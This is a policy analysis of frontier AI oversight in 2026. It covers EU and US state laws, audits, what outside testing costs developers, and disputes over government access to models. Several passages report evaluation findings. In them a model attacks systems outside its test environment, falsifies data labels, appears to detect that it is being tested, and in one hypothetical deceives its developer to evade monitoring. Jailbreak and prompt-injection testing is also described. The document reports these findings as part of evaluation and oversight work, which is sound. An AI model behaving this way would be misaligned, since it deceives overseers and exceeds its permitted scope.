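These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer risks the same fine for giving misleading answers or refusing access as for breaking the underlying rules.

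It is hard to predict how much work these powers will create for developers, because the Act sets no timetable for requests and the AI Office would evaluate a model mostly when documents are not enough. A developer might never have to hand over a model if its records are thorough, but otherwise it could face a compulsory evaluation in addition to the voluntary ones it has agreed to in London and Washington.

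Most large developers aim to comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must convince the AI Office that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

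The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for systemic risk. A developer can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. That exemption could become a large loophole while so few organisations can do the work, although delaying a release because no evaluator was free would be harsh. The developer reports the results to the AI Office when it releases the model, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

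### One template in three states

The American state laws follow the template of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state to adopt the template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. This act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its main duties start a year later.

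All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

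A large developer has to do much the same things in each state:

- **Framework:** It must publish a document that explains how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must then follow that document. It reviews the framework every year and publishes and justifies any important change within 30 days.
- **Transparency report:** When it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must summarise its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A voluntary test by UK AISI or CAISI would belong here. A system card that contains this information is enough.
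- **Internal use:** It must send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months.
- **Incidents:** It must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation but can fine up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue.

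New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing the developer's owners, offices and contacts. Operating without one can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day. The developers share the cost of running each scheme. New York's new oversight office, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the three laws' requirements could diverge even if no legislature changes the laws.

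The developer chooses the thresholds at which it will consider a model dangerous, and the law requires it to follow its own framework. This gives companies some reason to make modest promises, which are easier to keep. Publishing the frameworks discourages this, since customers, journalists and rivals can compare them and notice when one becomes weaker. But outsiders can't tell from a framework whether the company follows it.

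### The yearly audit in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the law's audit requirement as its main departure from the laws of California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

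From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to comply. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to technical experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

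The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, without taking copies or even notes. This is a sensible compromise, though an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a critical finding later.

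The report must give an opinion on whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any important departures from the rules. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

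Illinois officials may never see the full audit report. If they ask for access, the developer must grant it "with redactions", and the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret or a security risk. But the law also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some. The attorney general may have to settle whether officials are entitled to unredacted reports.

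A developer breaks the law if it fails to have an audit done or fails to follow its own framework. An audit may reveal the second failure, but the penalties don't depend directly on the auditor's opinion. The auditor therefore mainly supplies evidence to the public and to the one official who can go to court.

The auditor does not have to test a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing, so a developer that promises none in its framework can pass the audit without any.

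Illinois can accept only a federal regime in place of its own. The state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least broadly equivalent and that require independent audits. A developer that complies with them can then count as complying with the Illinois law. New York's provision is narrower because it covers only incident reports, and the developer must still send the state a copy of each. Neither law lets a developer substitute an audit done for another state or the European Union.

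### California's rules for auditors

California does not require audits of frontier developers, but on 9 September 2026 the governor approved two laws about the people who might conduct them.

SB 813 creates approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Candidates will have to show technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. They may accept market-rate fees, so long as these don't depend on the result. Once approved, they report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and funding.

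SB 813 doesn't require developers to use an approved body. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier draft offered a stronger incentive. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model before the harm occurred. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This gives developers less reason to volunteer, but it also keeps them from buying a degree of legal protection from an assessor.

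Under SB 813, the agency must also limit duplication where practicable by accepting reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements". Unlike the New York and Illinois clauses, this one isn't limited to federal rules. It would be more useful if it were attached to a mandatory requirement for developers.

AB 1405 places requirements on AI auditors, not developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a voluntary check of whether a developer follows SB 53 would probably qualify. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

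Registered auditors must refuse an audit if a business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the developer in a position with material responsibility for the matter under audit. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterward, but legislators dropped this. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead.

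### What an audit examines beyond a model test

Legislators have written these rules before auditors have agreed on what makes a good AI audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal so far, recommends that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with regulations, industry best practice and the developer's own policies. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information to do this.

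Some argue that even a rigorous test of one model can mislead people about the company. Risk also depends on the hardware, the software around the model and managers' decisions, and a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. On this view, auditors should also examine governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power, and should interview staff. They might learn from an interview, for example, that a manager overruled the safety team before a launch, which they could not learn by testing the model.

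Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or of users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

This is much wider than the American state laws, which deal only with catastrophes. An audit done for Illinois, for example, might not cover whether a developer's chatbot harms lonely teenagers.

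The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
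| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, even the best audits available today can't rule out that a determined company has fooled its auditor. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on any single audit, and perhaps to have more than one.

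The Illinois audit only partly matches AAL-2. Its rules on access and internal controls are similar, since the auditor can see private documents and has to judge how the company is run, but its standard of comparison is narrower. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria and measure a company against the industry's best practice, whereas the Illinois auditor reports on compliance with the law and, through it, with a framework the developer wrote.

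Timing is another difference. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with a new review of each major release and automated monitoring of the rest. Illinois requires one audit a year. If the auditor finishes in March and the developer releases a new model in April, the public could wait about a year for an independent view of how the company handled the release.

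Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate models or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They would benefit from the market that the paper recommends, which is a reason to examine its claims about demand carefully. But the paper also proposes safeguards that would partly work against that interest, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts to stop developers shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

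### Promises without penalties

Some commitments are voluntary, including the early access that the US government seeks under its executive order of June 2026. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord includes Meta, which refused to sign the European Code and has no testing agreement with CAISI.

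The accord may lead to better audits if board members take the auditor seriously, as they do financial auditors. It is unlikely to relieve a developer of its duties in Illinois, because the state can accept only a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires an audit, and the accord is voluntary. A developer could still try to hire one auditor to satisfy both the accord and the state.

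Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to go further by embedding third-party evaluators in their companies. Dario Amodei proposed this for AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals decided. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match this.

An evaluator who works inside the company could follow a model through training and see problems that a visitor with ten days' access would miss. Embedding evaluators comes closer than a yearly audit to the continuous checking that Brundage and colleagues recommend. It might also reduce the number of separate requests, if outside bodies were willing to rely on the embedded evaluators' findings. But evaluators who work alongside the staff they are checking may come to adopt their outlook. The value of the pledges will depend on who chooses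 and pays the evaluators, and on whether they can publish a finding that the company dislikes.

### One release in four jurisdictions

Suppose a developer earned $2 billion in 2027 and trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On 1 March 2028 it releases the model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It has signed the European Code, and Congress has not overridden the state laws. The table lists its main duties.

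| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois | Could one file serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice or registration | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year | Mostly, for the two statements |
| Safety framework | Send to the AI Office | Publish and review yearly | Publish and review yearly | Publish and review yearly | Yes, if it meets the most detailed rules |
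| Report on the model | Send to the AI Office at release, then update at least every six months | Publish at release | Publish at release | Publish at release, with machine-readable summaries | Yes, for the underlying assessments |
| Outside evaluation | Required under the Code, with exceptions | Disclose its extent | Disclose its extent | Disclose its extent | Yes |
| Risks from internal use | No separate quarterly summary | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Yes |
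| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | The facts, but not the decision to report |
| Independent audit | No yearly audit | None | None | Every year | It can draw on all of the above |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | – |

Much of the evidence these laws require is the same. The developer needs one serious assessment of whether its model could escape control, attack computer systems or help someone build a weapon. It can use that assessment in its report to the AI Office and in a single system card for the three states. The European report is more detailed and need not be public in full, so it makes sense to write it first and cut it down for the system card. The frameworks the states require cover nearly identical topics, although New York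 requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail". A framework written for New York should therefore satisfy the other two states.

Reusing the same work across states reduces research much more than it reduces filings. Four quarterly assessments of internal use become 12 summaries, because the developer sends a summary of each assessment to an agency in each of the three states. The agencies may agree to other schedules, so a developer could at least ask them all for the same dates. Duties under both the New York and Illinois laws are "cumulative" with those under other laws. Unless a federal rule qualifies as a substitute, the developer has to satisfy each state separately, even if it files the same document in all of them.

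Reporting incidents causes more trouble, because the definitions differ as well as the deadlines. If thieves copied the model's weights in June 2028 and nobody was hurt, the developer would have five days to report the theft under the European Code as a serious cybersecurity breach. The state laws treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would probably not have to report it under those laws.

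If the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days, even if it stops the model before any harm occurs. Europe's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so the AI Office might not learn of the deception until the next model report. A cautious developer could report both incidents to all of these authorities within 72 hours, which would be simpler but would tell regulators more than the law requires.

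The cheapest arrangement might be to hire one firm for both the outside evaluation that the European Code requires and the Illinois audit. The Illinois ban on financial interests does not clearly rule this out, since the law allows a developer to pay the auditor for its services. But the firm would then be checking, among other things, whether the developer had made proper use of the firm's own evaluation. From 2029, AB 1405 would forbid a firm from auditing its own work in this way if the audit also covered compliance with California law and the evaluation counted as the firm's work. Using two firms that share the same evidence would make the audit more independent and less likely to break a later rule.

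The developer would risk a much smaller fine for skipping the Illinois audit than for defying the EU. If it failed to get an audit in 2028, Illinois could fine it at most $1 million (0.05% of its revenue) for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The EU could fine it up to $60 million for refusing to give the AI Office access to its model. Bad publicity might hurt the developer more than the Illinois fine. Even so, a company of this size could afford to skip an audit it considers a waste of time, but not to refuse an evaluation by the AI Office.

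## What overlapping requests cost developers

A second outside tester usually burdens a developer less than the first, because much of the preparation can be reused for later testers. Other burdens grow with each request. Delay to a release can outweigh all the others, but the delay depends more on whether tests run one after another or at the same time than on how many there are.

### Shared costs and repeated costs

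The burden has six parts, most of which include both a fixed burden for each model and an added burden for each tester.

| Cost | Once per model | Again for each tester |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access | A test system separate from the public product | Contract, security checks, accounts and any special version of the model |
| Specialist staff | Background documents and a version with reduced safeguards | Answering questions and reproducing findings |
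| Computing | Very little | Every test run |
| Paperwork | One full risk assessment | Adapting, filing and correcting each body's copy |
| Delay | The longest single test | More weeks, but only if testers take turns |
| Exposure of secrets | None | One more organisation that could leak them |

OpenAI arranged several kinds of access for the outside testers of its latest flagship model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio, the biology evaluator, worked with a pre-release version, a version that would not refuse dangerous biology questions, and two configurations with safeguards. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, had a near-final version whose reasoning it could read. Other firms looked for jailbreaks using a special API that showed which layer of safeguards had blocked a request.

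Once a developer has built one of these versions, it can offer the same version to another tester with fairly little extra work. Two institutes that request even slightly different access therefore burden the developer more than two that request identical access.

Staff time is harder to share. UK AISI found that the interface it was using often failed to supply summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Someone at the developer has to look into a problem like this, and the next tester's software may run into a different one. Findings also take time to check. If two testers report the same flaw, the developer has to read both reports but only needs to fix the flaw once. The fix is needed because of the flaw, so it would be unfair to count it as part of the burden of testing.

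More tests require more computing. OpenAI reported that one part of its own automated search for jailbreaks took about 200,000 hours on A100 chips or their equivalent, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. That is about eight days on 1,000 such chips, and would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A single outside exercise can be much smaller. UK AISI's ten attempts on its simulated company network could use up to a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed $10 per million. Better models can also make a test cheaper. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra's hacking abilities, estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much as with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

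Developers still have to update their documentation after a model launches. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and amended the system card on three later dates that month, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. Because the card was a single public document, OpenAI could make each correction once. If it had written a separate report for each of five authorities, it would have had to work out which of them needed the new figures.

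Each additional tester increases the risk that a developer's secrets will leak, a cost that isn't billed. As an invented example, suppose each tester independently has a 1% chance of leaking something important. With five testers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If each leak would cost the developer $50 million, each tester adds $500,000 to the expected loss, which could easily exceed the cost of the staff and computing that tester uses. The true risk depends heavily on the kind of access each tester has.

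### A simple cost model

The total can be written as

C = S + nT + wD

where S is the shared set-up cost, n is the number of testers, T is the cost of serving each one, w is the number of weeks by which testing delays the release, and D is the cost of each week of delay. The expected loss from leaks can go into T.

Suppose five testers need two weeks each. The set-up costs $1 million, each tester costs $200,000 and each week of delay costs $1 million. All these figures are illustrative.

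| Schedule | Weeks of delay | Set-up | Five testers | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 10 | $1m | $1m | $10m | $12m |
| All at once | 2 | $1m | $1m | $2m | $4m |

The developer does the same work for the same five testers under both schedules, but the first costs three times as much. A sixth tester would add $2.2 million to the first schedule and $200,000 to the second. When a developer complains about the number of testers, the problem may be their timing.

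The table overstates the delay if the release would have had to wait anyway. Before a release, developers run their own safety tests and prepare for the launch, and outside testers can work during that time. If the developer's own work takes three weeks, five outside tests in sequence delay the release by seven weeks, and five in parallel don't delay it at all. The totals fall to $9 million for tests in sequence and $2 million for tests in parallel.

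However, parallel testing may burden a developer more per tester than in the model. Five teams could all need the same biologist or security engineer in the same week. They might also find it harder to build on each other's results, and any repairs would come after all five had tested the unrepaired version. A developer might reasonably compromise between the two schedules by starting with two testers and adding the others later.

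The cost of a week's delay is the least certain number. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $10 million a week, so delaying a model expected to raise revenue by a tenth would cost about $1 million a week. If the developer also postpones the model's successor, some of that money may only arrive later. If the successor comes out on schedule, the developer has one week less to sell the model as its best and loses that revenue.

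A week's delay can matter more when developers are competing. Epoch AI found that the leading model held its place for a median of about seven weeks. If rivals keep to their own schedules, a two-week delay might cut a model's time in the lead from seven weeks to five, and a ten-week delay could mean that a rival overtakes it before it comes out. If all developers submit to the same tests, they lose about the same amount of time, and the order of release need not change. Delay also matters less for a model that would never have led, and customers may stay with a familiar product even after a better one appears.

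Actual tests are often shorter than two weeks. Apollo had three days with Astra, and SecureBio had four. Five tests of three to five working days each would take three to five weeks in sequence, or a week in parallel. Keeping tests this short saves the developer a week or two but leaves some questions open. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether the model would stick to its intended goals and limits), because the testing period was short and the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. UK AISI also ran short of time and could not complete its tests of how well overseers could monitor Astra when it was carrying out tasks on its own.

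### How many outsiders test a model

OpenAI named five outside testers in the Astra system card and mentioned four private organisations that it did not name.

| Tester | Type | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government | Alignment, and how easily overseers could monitor the model's reasoning |
| Apollo Research | Private | Alignment, especially deception and sabotage |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological abilities and safeguards |
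| Irregular | Private | Hacking abilities |
| Gray Swan | Private | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other material |
| Four unnamed organisations | Private | Jailbreaks |

The total number of testers is between five and nine, since some of the named testers may be among the unnamed four. Only one of the named testers is a government body. OpenAI didn't describe any test by CAISI, but CAISI may have done work that OpenAI could not publish.

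Two named testers, UK AISI and Apollo, covered alignment but ran different experiments. UK AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where it appeared to have internet access, and checked whether it would attack systems outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In one of Apollo's six environments, Astra was supposed to label data for a study of AI welfare and falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A developer who allowed only one of these testers would have saved some staff time but lost the different kind of evidence the other provided.

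There was more overlap in the search for jailbreaks, and OpenAI paid for this duplication because it wanted it. Four organisations searched for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. SecureBio separately checked whether the safeguards refused harmful biology requests, and OpenAI ran its own searches. OpenAI had worked with such organisations for years, and it said that long relationships let them learn its systems and refine their attacks.

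Government testers can overlap too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier 2026 model, has separate sections on tests of hacking ability by Irregular and two government bodies, CAISI and UK AISI. This is the clearest example of the overlap that developers might complain about, although we can't tell from these sections whether the testers asked for the same access or ran the same experiments. For Astra, only Irregular's section covers hacking ability as such. UK AISI said it intended to run further cyber evaluations, so the number of outside organisations testing for this risk may have risen after the launch.

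*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the specialist evaluator Irregular, covers three sets of tests, the largest of which had 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an institute repeated all 226, it would add a lot of computing to check a single score. It would have a better reason to use the developer's time if it brought a classified test of the same abilities.

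Both counts come from OpenAI and may not be typical. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on external testing, but developers use outside testers for different purposes, and a company with large in-house teams may want fewer. The counts also exclude anyone whose work was confidential, so they are a lower bound on the number of testers. They are also evidence that most of the known testers were private.

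### What developers have said

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), part of a series of technical reports on how developers manage serious risks, describes how members use outside testers and what limits that use. A report by the companies' own association would be a natural place to complain about overlapping requests.

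According to the Forum, repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing, and it may be impossible if the method relies on trade secrets or on equipment the developer can't safely share. An outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum also says that open-ended tests are expensive, particularly if the tester has to invent new methods, and that few people have both skill in testing models and deep knowledge of biology or another relevant field.

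But the Forum doesn't complain that several governments ask for the same tests. Its closest comment is a recommendation that developers tell outside testers about known vulnerabilities, to avoid redundant effort. It also regrets the lack of technical standards, which leads testers to design their studies differently and makes results hard to compare. The Forum doesn't blame government institutes for the wasted work in either case.

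The Forum says developers can benefit from outside testers, who can confirm their results, examine the same claims with different methods, or supply expertise the developers lack. Using outside expertise can save money, because a company can bring in specialists when it needs them instead of employing experts on every possible danger. The Forum considers outside testing particularly useful in classified areas, where developers may not have the necessary data, which is a case for institutes like CAISI and UK AISI.

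The Forum's report reflects its members' interest in keeping outside testing flexible. It repeatedly recommends testing "where appropriate" and leaves the developer to decide when that is. The Forum may also have avoided criticising governments whose goodwill its members depend on. The lack of a complaint in the report therefore doesn't prove that companies are content, but the report also can't be cited as evidence that institutes are overburdening them.

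Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to tests by both CAISI and UK AISI, when it could have chosen one or neither. It may have had political reasons too, but it evidently thought the benefits of a second government tester were worth the trouble. OpenAI wrote that giving its private testers heightened access helped it find and fix jailbreaks.

Objections to regulation are different from complaints about repeated testing. The European Code of Practice covers much more than outside testing, so Meta's refusal to sign it doesn't show that the company was tired of repeated evaluations. The US government's objection to burdensome foreign rules and CEPA's warning about a patchwork of regimes were about rules and standards.

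The two complaints have different remedies. A company that must report the same incident under several laws needs legislators to align the laws' definitions and deadlines. If it has trouble scheduling two voluntary testers, it can ask them to work at the same time or turn one away. A developer who cites the number of AI laws as a reason to admit fewer testers is treating evidence of the reporting burden as evidence of the testing burden.

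### Does the evidence support the complaint?

Neither the Forum nor OpenAI gives a total for what outside testing costs or how long it delays a release. OpenAI's 200,000 chip-hours measure part of its own testing, which it would presumably have done without any institute. The days that Apollo and SecureBio spent with Astra measure how long they had access, and OpenAI may have been doing other work on the model during that time. Estimating the delay requires knowing when the model was otherwise ready and how long it then waited for testers.

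A developer could quite easily publish data on the burden of overlapping requests. It could record the staff hours and computing each tester required, and the number of days when an unfinished outside test was the only thing delaying the launch. It would also have to separate questions that several testers asked from questions that only one did. Total spending on outside testing would be a poor measure of overlap, since the developer would have spent much of that money even with only one tester.

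The complaint is also weaker because developers can refuse. The Forum says developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how much access to give them. Transformer called it laudable that OpenAI and other companies let government and private evaluators test models before release, praise that makes sense only because the companies could say no. If five voluntary testers were too much of a burden, a developer could admit three, or give all five the same two weeks.

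Developers are not always free to refuse these requests. The EU AI Office can demand access by law, and signatories to the European Code must usually find an independent evaluator, though they can choose which one. A developer may also find it awkward to refuse a government that buys its products or regulates it, and a refusal can look suspicious if rivals have agreed. Smaller countries have less of this influence. The pressure is hardest to resist when it comes from the developer's own government, and a request from the US government can make it harder to satisfy one from the UK government.

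For the largest developers, the direct cost is probably small relative to revenue. In the illustrative model, set-up and five testers cost $2 million. That is 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, the level at which the American state laws treat a company as large, and 0.1% for one earning $2 billion. If the true cost were ten times higher, the shares would be 4% and 1%. These figures cover one release. A developer with several releases a year would pay for each, though it could reuse some of the set-up.

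Delay could change this conclusion. If a developer had four major releases a year and testing delayed each by ten weeks, the delays would total 40 weeks. At $1 million a week, they would cost $40 million, or 8% of revenue at the $500 million level, and the complaint would be serious. But delays that long would require every tester to wait for the one before to finish, and the short testing periods for Astra suggest that this is unlikely to be happening now.

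Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a developer can bear. A company with billions in sales may still have only a handful of people who understand a particular safeguard, and it can't hire more in the two weeks before a launch. Answering a fifth tester's questions may take time they need to fix the problems the first tester found. This is the developers' strongest argument, but it supports shared documents, an agreed testing period and fewer meetings more than it supports fewer independent tests.

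Using fewer resources for an evaluation can also weaken the evidence it provides. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that evaluations vary significantly in both respects. For example, reviewers can catch a badly designed test from its documents without using any computing, but they can't find errors that appear only when someone runs the test. The Forum suggests that targeted checks may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds, and that models near or above them may benefit from independent methods as well. The developer of a weak model therefore has a stronger case for being spared additional evaluations than the developer of a model like Astra.

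### Smaller developers

Set-up costs take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A $2 million cost would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $2 billion, but 4% for one earning $50 million. A small company may also have to build what a large one already has, such as a secure test system or a process for handling dangerous findings.

Large developers can spread these costs over more models too. Less than three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same system card. It reused the safeguards it had designed for their predecessors, and skipped its most advanced biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below an earlier model on the easier ones. A $1 million test system that serves four releases costs $250,000 per release. A company with one release a year has to charge the whole amount to a single model, and may have no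 earlier model whose results would justify skipping a test.

Newcomers could also have more trouble getting access to testers. The Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. If those organisations give priority to the large companies they have worked with before, a newcomer may have to wait, and a week's delay could hurt it more if it has only one product to sell. The European Code exempts developers who can't find an evaluator, which would spare a small company the wait but leave it without the outside check.

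Small developers are likely to receive requests from fewer bodies, however. The American state laws exempt small companies from most duties, and UK AISI and CAISI have little reason to assign scarce staff to a model well behind the frontier. The main exception is the EU, whose heavier duties depend by default on the amount of computing used in training. A company with modest sales could face those duties if it had raised enough money to train a very large model.

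A company that releases its weights for anyone to download may have less to arrange. An institute can test the model on its own computers after release, as CAISI did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, without a contract, special access or any of the developer's time. The developer also doesn't have to delay the launch. But nobody can withdraw the weights once people have copied them, so a test after release comes too late to prevent the spread of a dangerous model.

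Small developers may also gain more from each tester than large ones. A start-up that can't afford a biologist could learn a great deal from an institute that employs several, and a favourable result might reassure customers who have never heard of the company. The first outside test could therefore be worth paying for even at 4% of revenue. A small company would find the second and third tests hardest to justify, particularly if each tester wants a slightly different version of the model and a report in its own format.

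## Conflicting government demands over access to models in 2026

When several governments test the same model, the developer bears the burden of the overlap. The main dispute of 2026, however, was over whether some governments could test a model at all. It began in April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and continued with that model's successors. The US government temporarily barred foreigners from accessing two models, asked developers to withhold other models from British testers, and then reportedly changed its position.

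### The EU's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to Project Glasswing, a group of selected companies that would use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers found them. UK AISI also got access. On 15 April, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited AISI's tests and warned companies that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

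No EU body had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and could not yet speculate about access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested Mythos, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused a request by then.

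OpenAI approached the Commission and offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission welcomed the offer before deciding who would use the model. Regnier named the AI Office, the Commission's digital department and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as possible users. He gave no details of how the recipient would secure its access, which a cautious developer would want to know before granting it.

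Anthropic proposed in late May to let ENISA use Mythos, but the two sides argued for months over the type and scope of access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic also told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, so EU officials raised this with the American administration. Mint reported in June that the EU was getting the model, although the Commission had welcomed only "potential future access".

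That month Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved partners and launched Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By the time of the debate, the US government had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. One peer said it had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply.

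Anthropic took the models off the global market for several weeks after the US authorities found a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The ban applied even to foreigners who worked for American AI companies. In the Lords, one peer defended it as an urgent response to a security flaw. Another said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, and asked for a law that would let the institute delay or block a release. The minister did not agree, saying existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own sectors. Early access had let Britain warn Anthropic about the models, but only the US government could make the company withdraw them.

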